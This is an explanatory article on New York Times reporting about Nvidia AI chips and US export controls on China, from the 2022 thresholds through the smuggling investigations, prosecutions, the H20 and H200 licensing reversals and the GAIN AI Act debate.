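# New York Times coverage of AI chips, Nvidia and US export controls

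## AI chips and the October 2022 export controls

An AI chip is a processor that does the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, and since 2022 the US government has limited which ones Nvidia may sell to China. The limits are export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The New York Times has covered the subject since the government first notified Nvidia of the limits in August 2022.

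### What the chips do and who designs them

A standard microprocessor works through complicated calculations one after another, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple ones at once. Nvidia started in 1993 by making chips for video games, which repeat the same small calculation for every point of the picture. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, needs similar processing. Training one involves multiplying and adding large tables of numbers over and over, and most of these calculations can run at the same time because they don't depend on each other's results.

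In August 2023 the Times attributed Nvidia's lead to software at least as much as to fast hardware, in an article that also ran as Jordan News' *How Nvidia built a competitive moat around AI chips*. In 2006 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, announced CUDA, which let programmers use GPUs for work other than graphics. After researchers used GPUs to make a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, Nvidia turned the whole company towards AI, which it said cost more than $30 billion over a decade. It wrote hundreds of libraries (ready-made pieces of code), and in 2017 it began adjusting its GPUs for AI calculations and selling complete computers. Rivals then had to match Nvidia's software and computers as well as its chips. "Everybody builds on Nvidia first," said Naveen Rao, who had worked on a competing chip at a start-up that Intel bought.

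Nvidia accounted for more than 70 percent of AI chip sales, according to the research firm Omdia. Nvidia would not discuss prices, but executives and analysts told The New York Times that an H100, the company's newest AI chip at the time, cost $15,000 to more than $40,000. The start-up Inflection AI was buying 22,000 of them, for a total of at least $330 million and perhaps more than $880 million at those prices. Competition has since grown slightly. In a later article, *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia’s A.I. Chip Supremacy*, the Times credited the two companies with "small but meaningful dents".

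### Why chips can be governed

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute, the computing power available to train or run AI models, is the best of the few things a government can use to influence AI. Anyone can copy the other technical ingredients, data and algorithms, at almost no cost once they are public. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that its holder can unplug, and while one user runs a calculation on it, nobody else can use that capacity.

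Chips are also hard to hide in the quantities that matter. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a 20,000-chip H100 cluster that Amazon's cloud business announced. Each server holds eight chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs 2,500 servers and more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site like that needs permits and a large power supply, and analysts can usually find it on satellite images. Inspectors can count the chips inside and look up how many operations each one does per second, but they can't measure a research team's talent this way.

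AI chips also have so few suppliers that influence over a handful of firms gives influence over nearly the whole supply. Nvidia designs over 90 percent of data-centre GPUs, a narrower market than the one Omdia measured. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced class of chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the layers of a chip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

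The same authors acknowledge that this approach has limits. Inspectors can find a data centre without learning which models run in it. Some specialised models could do harm with little compute, and thieves can copy a finished model like any other file. Controls also give buyers a reason to evade them and an excluded country a reason to build its own supply.

### The notice to Nvidia in August 2022

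In late August 2022, before issuing the October export controls, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China or Russia the A100, its main chip for AI data centres, or the H100, the A100's upcoming successor. Nvidia disclosed the notice in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 31 August, and Clark and Swanson (2022) reported it in a Times article of the same date, *U.S. Restricts Sales of Sophisticated Chips to China and Russia*. Don Clark covers semiconductors and had spent 23 years at The Wall Street Journal, while Ana Swanson covers trade and international economics. Tripp Mickle, another of the Times's main reporters on Nvidia, covers Silicon Valley.

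Most of the article, which the market research firm Yole Group reprinted at length, relies on statements by Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD. It cites Nvidia even for the official reason, the risk that the chips might go to military use in China or Russia. An anonymous source said that companies that make tools or design software had received similar letters in recent weeks. A Commerce Department spokesman said only that the department was reviewing its China policies and might adopt new measures. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the move "typical of scientific and technological hegemonism."

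Clark and Swanson wrote that the limits affected a business that had brought in about $400 million in Nvidia's most recent quarter. According to Converge Digest's report on the filing, however, the $400 million was a forecast of possible sales to China in the next quarter, which Nvidia might lose if customers refused its alternative products or the government withheld licences. Fortune (2022) also treated the figure as money the company stood to lose. The first number in the Times's coverage of the controls was therefore wrongly described as past revenue, though the error does not change the story.

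The requirement described in the filing also covered other chips at or above thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100", so officials were already restricting chips by performance rather than product name before the October controls.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

The full policy came out five weeks later. Until then, the partial disclosure caused a good deal of confusion, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

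Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China’s Access to Chip Technology*, reported, citing technology experts, that the rules appeared to be the broadest export controls in a decade. She compared them with the Trump administration's campaign against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which observers had found aggressive but scattershot. The new rules affected dozens of firms and covered chip-making equipment as well as chips. She took the licensing terms from a senior official's briefing the day before. According to the trade publication SupplyChainBrain's account of her article, Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, said on the record that the purpose was to keep technology with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services.

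The published text matches her description of the scope. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, the computers that contain them, parts for supercomputers, chipmaking equipment, and help from Americans to Chinese factories making advanced chips. Officials would review most license applications under a "presumption of denial", but would decide case by case for some factories in China owned by American or allied companies. The rules also covered chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision, the rules would have been nearly useless, because TSMC makes the most advanced chips in Taiwan.

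US officials were worried about China's army, but they restricted exports to the whole country. They said that China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so an exporter often cannot tell where a chip will end up. The uses they feared included nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and the surveillance of citizens. They gave industry almost no notice, and later said that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

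### The limit in numbers

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met two thresholds. It had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting memory, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score was the number of trillions of operations the chip could perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the values it handles. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that calculate at different precisions on one scale. In BIS's own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

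The data sheet from NVIDIA gives the A100 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The 8-bit figure, 624 trillion operations per second, gives the same score. The data sheet also lists doubled speeds, which depend on skipping zeros in the data, but the rule did not count those. The A100's link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second. The chip therefore exactly met the rule's threshold for link speed and exceeded the threshold for the score by four percent, which fits Nvidia's description of a limit set at about the A100's level.

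The traffic test made sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results constantly, so a slow link wastes much of their speed. But the controls applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to change only one figure. It kept the A100's arithmetic score of 4,992, cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800, which needed no licence. Nvidia made the same change to the H100 and called it the H800. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that all this was legal.

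BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it rewrote the test. A data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its link, which was enough to cover the A800. Officials also feared that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in greater numbers, but lowering the threshold to 1,600 for all chips would have restricted obsolete chips and gaming cards. So they added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres and is higher in newer designs. A data-centre chip scoring 1,600 or more needed a full licence if its density was at least 5.92. Chips below these limits still had to go through a faster review before export to China if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

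In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials told a commenter that they were keeping the traffic test. That reply looks like a mistake, because CSET and the legal publication National Law Review both describe the test as removed, and the new thresholds in Export Compliance Daily do not include it.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just under the new limits, as it had done with the old ones. The H20 does 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. It has 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. Because the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 a faster link than the A100's.

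| Chip | Score | Link (gigabytes per second) | Density | Restricted for China in 2022? | Restricted for China from late 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Once BIS published a threshold, chip designers knew exactly what they could build without exceeding it, and BIS could respond only by publishing a new one. The Biden administration expected to do so about once a year, according to CSET. The H20 stayed on sale to China until the Trump administration acted on it in 2025.

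The 2023 revision also extended the controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It required a licence for sales anywhere in the world if the exporter knew that a company headquartered in China was a party to the deal, so a Chinese firm could no longer lawfully buy restricted chips through a foreign subsidiary without permission. It could still rent chips in someone else's data centre and use them over a network, and CSET expected officials to address that next.

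In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced that it would expand its controls into a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced caps on the total computing power they could import, and China stayed shut out. Nvidia objected strongly. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

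### The objection that controls help Chinese chipmakers

From the start, critics argued that the controls would backfire. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* predicted that the rules would confirm Beijing's belief that Washington wanted to block China's rise, and so make it "double down" on producing its own chips. If that happened, the United States would have given up sales and influence and created a competitor.

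In July 2023, the New York Times's magazine published Alex W. Palmer's article *‘An Act of War’*, with the line "Could the plan backfire?" beneath the headline. Palmer described the chip industry as a series of choke points, the best known being ASML's machines. This is close to the reasoning of Sastry and colleagues about suppliers, but his tone was different. He wrote that the October 2022 rules "amounted to a declaration of economic war on China", a phrase the paper reused for its podcast *The Sunday Read*. The World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet, cited the article as proof that the administration had been lying about its aims. BIS maintained that it had acted for national security and not to protect American trade.

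The officials answered the objection most fully in replies to public comments that came with the October 2023 revision. They conceded that the restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening, but said they had aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and nobody in China made, and that they would watch developments and adjust. Another commenter argued that China's military mostly uses older, Chinese-made chips and could develop better ones, though slowly and at high cost. Officials agreed that some weapons do not need the newest chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do.

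The policy was arguably meant to ensure that China could develop its own advanced chips only "slowly and at high cost". That works only as long as China cannot get the gateway items, so the policy depends mostly on the controls on chipmaking equipment and much less on the ban on the A100. In 2023 Huawei put a Chinese-made 7-nanometre-class chip, more advanced than many had expected, into its phones. Sastry and colleagues report that this increased worries that the controls were speeding up China's progress. They also report the reply that China had been working towards independence in chips long before October 2022. Both can be true. Because the Chinese effort began before the controls, a Chinese advance after 2022 is not by itself evidence against them. A critic would have to show that the advance came sooner than it would have without the controls.

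## Investigations of how restricted chips reach China

Selling a restricted Nvidia chip inside China does not break Chinese law, and by 2024 traders in the southern city of Shenzhen were offering such chips from stalls in an electronics market. Ana Swanson and Claire Fu described the trade in an August 2024 Times investigation, *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. They interviewed more than 85 current and former US officials, executives and industry analysts, read corporate records, and visited companies in Shenzhen, Beijing and Kunshan.

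To identify buyers, the reporters worked with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records. C4ADS searched more than 100,000 published procurement documents for the names of restricted chips and of servers that would contain them.

### Traders' claims and buyers' documents

One vendor told the reporters he could get the chips in two weeks. Another said companies came to him for 200 or 300 at a time. A third said he had recently sent servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed photos and a message to his supplier arranging an April delivery for $103 million. "The Shenzhen market cannot be restricted," he said, in a remark GZERO Media quoted from the article.

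This evidence does not prove that any chips were delivered, since vendors have reason to exaggerate and a shipment arranged by message may not have arrived. But other reporters had found a similar market. The Wall Street Journal had counted more than 70 distributors a month earlier and spoken to 25 of them, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them.

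The $103 million figure allows a rough check:

$103,000,000 ÷ 2,000 chips = $51,500 per chip

The real price per chip must have been lower, because the shipment held more than 2,000 chips and the buyer was paying for whole servers, which also contain ordinary processors, memory, storage and networking parts. Epoch AI estimates that the manufacturer would have charged about $50 million for the same hardware, so the buyer paid roughly double. A later court case gives a similar base price. In October 2024 a Texas company bought 60 H100 baseboards, the circuit boards that connect the chips, from Lenovo for $10.8 million, The Wire China reported. With up to eight chips on each board, that is at least $22,500 per chip, excluding the rest of the server. The trader's price is therefore believable for a black market, though that doesn't confirm that the sale took place.

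The evidence on buyers is firmer because it comes from their own procurement documents. Swanson and Fu reported that more than a dozen state-affiliated entities had bought restricted chips, while C4ADS counts 12. The US government had already flagged some of them for helping the Chinese military. The documents rarely show how a chip got to China or whether a seller already had it in stock before October 2022. C4ADS found trade records for a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and sent "similar server hardware" to Beijing, but these may not have been the same servers.

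The article also described Chinese research on nuclear weapons and torpedoes that used Nvidia chips and other American technology. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* attributed that research to the banned chips, a stronger claim than Swanson and Fu made.

The reporters wrote that the scale of the trade was unclear and that they had no evidence that any banned chips in the markets came directly from Nvidia. John Rizzo, a company spokesman, said that Nvidia complied with the controls and would act against customers who broke them, but that "we cannot track products after they are sold". However, Epoch AI quotes another news investigation in which a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require overseas buyers to run software that tracks the products'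 location.

### New companies for blacklisted ones

Some Chinese firms had an easier way to get American technology than smuggling. In June 2019 the US government put Sugon, a Chinese server maker, on the Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. That December former Sugon executives founded Nettrix, which became one of China's biggest AI server suppliers and worked with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft.

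All of Nettrix's top executives came from Sugon, according to Asia Times' account of the Times article, and the two companies shared a complex in Kunshan. Procurement documents showed Nettrix selling to several of Sugon's customers. Nettrix denied helping Sugon get around the sanctions and said its sales broke no rules. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told the Times that enforcement was "an enormously difficult job". BIS had an annual budget of $191 million for all its work.

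The Times found a similar arrangement in California two years later, in an investigation published on 6 September 2026. In March 2023 the US government added Inspur, another large Chinese server maker, to the Entity List over its work for China's military. Soon afterwards the sign on Inspur's Silicon Valley office changed to Aivres, but the staff stayed the same. According to Asia Times's summary of the investigation, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200.

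The total is more than fifty times the Shenzhen trader's deal, and these figures rest on better evidence than the Shenzhen prices. The reporters and the trade-data firm ImportGenius analysed thousands of shipping records, and the Times also used corporate documents, supply contracts, site visits and interviews with more than a dozen officials, executives and analysts. But shipping records mostly show where a server was delivered, and the Times traced much of the equipment to data centres in Southeast Asia, some of which served the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Alibaba. Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence in saying that the exports were diverted to China.

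The Times found a separate supply line into China itself. *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026), a summary in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that a company called Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. More than 1,500 of the servers had prices that matched high-end AI equipment, which is strong circumstantial evidence but does not identify the chips. Maginfra has no formal link to Inspur, but it has state backing and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors on its patents had worked for Inspur.

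Inspur, Aivres, Maginfra, ByteDance and Alibaba did not answer the Times's questions. Rizzo said Nvidia did not support diversion, which means passing controlled products on to buyers who could not legally buy them. He said Nvidia sold to well-known partners and worked with them to keep sales within the rules. Aivres was one of those partners. In May 2026, Nvidia had named it among more than 20 companies putting its next generation of servers into full production.

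### Smuggling, lawful resale and remote access

Sending a restricted chip to China by any route without the required licence is smuggling, but Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia could be lawful. Nvidia's sale to a company in California is a domestic sale, not an export. Aivres was not on the Entity List, even when BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed firm, but The Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur held only 33 percent of Aivres. Shipments to several Southeast Asian countries also needed no licence until November 2026, as long as no Chinese-headquartered company was a party to the deal.

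US law bars any company from buying restricted products on behalf of a blacklisted one. Whether Aivres broke the law therefore depends partly on whether it was acting for Inspur, which is why the shared history of their offices and staff matters. The Times wrote only that Aivres appeared to be using loopholes. Four officials told the paper anonymously that the government had begun looking into the company, but it was unclear how far the inquiry had got. In May 2026, after the exports the Times counted, BIS issued guidance that chipmakers need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is.

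The Chinese customers of these data centres were renting chips abroad, a practice known as remote access that US rules still generally allowed. One Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, used 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta that it could not have imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to remote access, but in September the bill still needed Senate approval.

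The government then tightened the hardware rules in November 2026 by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to several Southeast Asian countries. Nvidia told manufacturers including Dell and Super Micro to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026).

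### Later records from inside China

Three days after the Aivres article, C4ADS (2026) reported that universities and research institutions in China had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

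These numbers are small, but C4ADS argues that they almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the records named and its procurement data covered about six months. This is reasonable, but the records cannot show how much larger the trade is. Some of the individual cases are also weaker evidence than the total suggests. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), an earlier fact sheet on the same contracts, gives four examples. Only one is an awarded contract that names a restricted GPU, and it was for four A100s for a state telecoms institute. Another is a tender that a university had not yet awarded.

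In a larger search with similar results, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen, and concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not cut off the military. Purchases continued, and in October 2026 a blacklisted university with close ties to the army bought two H200s for about $123,000, according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). By then the United States had allowed some H200 sales to China, but buyers on the Entity List still needed their own licences.

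The Times published its most direct evidence of restricted hardware in China in December 2026, in an investigation that The Straits Times also ran as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Chinese companies had pledged servers as collateral for loans, and the lenders' filings with the central bank listed the servers' serial numbers. Reporters matched the numbers to records on the websites of the manufacturers, Super Micro and Gigabyte, and found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. Most held H100s or H200s, and 28 held Blackwells. At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would hold about 3,200 chips in total, more than in the Shenzhen deal. The Chinese companies had ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre operator. Super Micro said it did not do business with the companies, and Gigabyte said it was looking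 into the matter.

### Prosecutions

US prosecutors have since described in court much of what the Shenzhen traders told the Times. In the Texas case, the businessman Alan Hao Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the H100 baseboards were for an American user, when the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier took them from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Hong Kong through Singapore. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. The Department of Justice said they and others had falsified shipping papers and exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million of the funding came from China.

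In November 2025 prosecutors charged four other people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, CyberScoop reported. In the largest case, in March 2026, prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro. According to Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, and prosecutors explicitly say $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. If the charges are true, one group moved about five times the value of the Shenzhen deal in those two months. Super Micro says it is cooperating.

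Penalties for individuals have sometimes been light. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips. Companies have paid more. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures over 12 months, though that total covers all kinds of semiconductor technology.

### Estimates of the total

Smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their middle estimate was about 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated that the total through 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of all the computing power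 in China.

Epoch AI estimated the total by combining a supply-side estimate with a demand-side one. For the supply side, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations. It then adjusted that sum for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators catch between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling. That range is a guess based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

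The demand-side method follows the CNAS model and relies on reporting like the Times's 2024 investigation. The estimates therefore can't independently confirm what the traders told Swanson and Fu, and the estimates' agreement with each other is weaker support than it looks. They also count only hardware that physically entered China, so they exclude servers Aivres sent to Southeast Asia that stayed there, even if Chinese companies used them every day.

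## The Trump administration's reversals and the argument over limiting compute

While smugglers were moving restricted chips into China, Nvidia was selling the H20 there legally. China brought in 13 percent of the company's revenue in 2024, according to the newsletter article *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. The H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100, but it has more memory and reads from it faster. Running a finished model depends heavily on fast memory, because the model has to fetch its stored numbers repeatedly as it writes an answer. Some analysts therefore doubted that Nvidia had weakened the chip in a meaningful way.

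### The H20 ban and Huang's campaign

In early April 2025, people in the chip industry widely expected the government to restrict the H20. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the administration put the plan on hold after Jensen Huang attended a $1-million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. Fortune (2025) linked the change to Huang's promise to invest $500 billion in the United States. But later that month the administration announced that Nvidia would need licences to ship the H20 to China, and it apparently had no intention of granting them.

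In July the administration changed course again. *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (Kurtenbach, 2025) reported that Nvidia had announced approval to sell the chip. AMD got the same assurance for its equivalent, the MI308. The White House said it changed the policy because China had eased its limits on exports of rare-earth magnets, which American defence, car and technology companies need.

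Tripp Mickle of the Times told a different story that month, in an article excerpted by OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. He described months of lobbying in which Huang travelled with Trump, met him in the Oval Office, testified before Congress and courted White House officials who favoured global business. Huang also took his case to David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, according to Parks (2025), in *How Jensen Huang Got Trump to Greenlight AI Chips for China*. Sacks later spoke out against a House bill to limit chip sales. (Parks's summary of Mickle's reporting gets the dates wrong. It puts the ban in late 2024, before Trump took office.)

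Huang told Trump that the H20 was far inferior to Nvidia's best chips, and that banning it gave Chinese competitors a market they would otherwise have to compete for. He also argued that American chips should remain the global standard. When Nvidia resumed sales, he said in a statement quoted by Windows Central that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack". This reasoning depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips would have to redo much of it to switch to Huawei's, so every sale makes them a little more dependent on an American supplier.

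Huang denied having changed Trump's mind. Mickle's account and the White House's are compatible, since a president who wanted a trade concession from China could also have come to think the H20 was a minor thing to give up. But the April dinner is a reason not to credit Huang with too much influence, because he had access to Trump then as well and the ban came anyway.

### A share for the government

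In August 2025 the Financial Times first reported that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in return for the licences. The New York Times (2025) published its own report on 10 August. Fortune (2025) wrote that the deal turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip".

Former officials objected that the government was trading a national security decision for money. Earlier administrations had refused when China tried to negotiate on those terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the report suggested that Congress might examine whether the government had the authority to take the proceeds.

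On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and said he would let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to "approved customers" in China, Boak (2025), in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*, reported. The H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. On the scale BIS uses, that is

989 × 16 = 15,824

or nearly seven times the H20's score and more than three times the 2022 threshold. The government's share also rose, to 25 percent. Nvidia would bring the chips through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect the money as a tariff, Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explained. A charge on imports doesn't run into the ban on taxing exports in the same way.

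The next day, awkwardly, prosecutors announced the Texas smuggling case, which included H200s, and warned that such shipments risked "compromising America's technological edge", as Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025) pointed out.

BIS formalised the decision in January 2026, when it began judging applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). How strictly officials applied the conditions is in dispute. The Information's *U.S.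 Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

The administration loosened other controls too. In July 2026 it made Nvidia chips easier to export to the United Arab Emirates, a decision Kessler defended before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS had added no Chinese companies to its restricted list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported a month earlier that the Commerce Department was holding back more than 100 proposed additions, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) covers both points.

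### Beijing's refusal

Nvidia won permission to sell the H200 to China, but China did not want it. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Nvidia had not delivered any. That month Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing at the last minute, which Semafor took as a sign that the two governments might break the impasse.

They didn't. The following week Meaghan Tobin and Tripp Mickle reported in the Times that Chinese officials had steered companies towards domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon. "They chose not to. They want to try to develop their own," Trump said of the Chinese, in a passage also found in World Trade Scanner's *US No to Nvidia H200 Chip for China*. China's internet regulator had already ordered companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel orders for Nvidia's AI chips in September 2025, according to a Financial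 Times report summarised by CSET (2025). Low (2026), a blogger who reposted part of the Times article, guessed that Beijing was holding out for Blackwell chips.

The refusal was partial. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that in August China let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences, though each company had to keep most of its US allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland. On 17 November, days after Huang resigned and one day after a new US rule against remote access, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products there in the third quarter.

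Two days later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the licence records, which are normally confidential. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

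These numbers are easy to misread. Chris McGuire, a former official, told Reuters that over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" went to firms the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. His percentage is right for approvals. The figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD add up to 272,000, or 31 percent of the total. But the tables mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes noted. Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of how many chips did arrive. Suppose everything it sold in the third quarter was H200s, at no less than the $22,500 per chip that Alan Hao Hsu's company paid for H100s:

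$2,400,000,000 ÷ $22,500 ≈ 107,000 chips

That would be at most about an eighth of the approved total. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", and the Commerce Department said its January rule had added significant security requirements.

### The GAIN AI Act and the "doomers"

Congress had tried to set its own limits before the H200 decision. In September 2025 the Senate was considering the GAIN AI Act, an amendment by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, to the annual defence bill. It would have required chipmakers to meet American demand before selling advanced AI chips to China, Russia and certain other countries. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* adds that the restriction would have covered countries that host, or plan to host, a military or intelligence base of one of those adversaries.

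Nvidia, which stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year, fought the bill in an unusual way, by portraying it as the product of "A.I. doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, Mickle and Cade Metz reported in The New York Times (2025). They traced the label to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which some members took up the dangers of AI. The opposite label in Silicon Valley is "accelerationist", for someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible for its economic benefits. Republican supporters of the bill were shocked to find themselves in this dispute. Banks called his proposal an "America First amendment" and said he did not know how anybody could be against it.

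The label was plainly wrong as a description of Banks. He is a China hawk, and the bill concerns who gets chips first, not whether a model might escape control. But Nvidia had identified a real alliance. Some people who feared an AI catastrophe supported limits on China because compute is the easiest part of AI to govern, while Banks supported them to keep America ahead. The two groups could back the same bill and still disagree about what to do with the lead. People who feared a catastrophe might want to use it to develop AI more slowly and carefully at home, which no accelerationist would accept.

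Supporters of the bill argued that American companies should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants" for scarce chips. They included Microsoft and Amazon, according to Particle.news' *White House Urges Congress to Reject GAIN AI Export Curbs*. Both had an obvious interest in the bill because they buy enormous quantities of chips and rent them out. Nvidia said its American customers faced no shortage. If so, the bill would have cost it few sales, since there would have been no unmet American orders to fill first.

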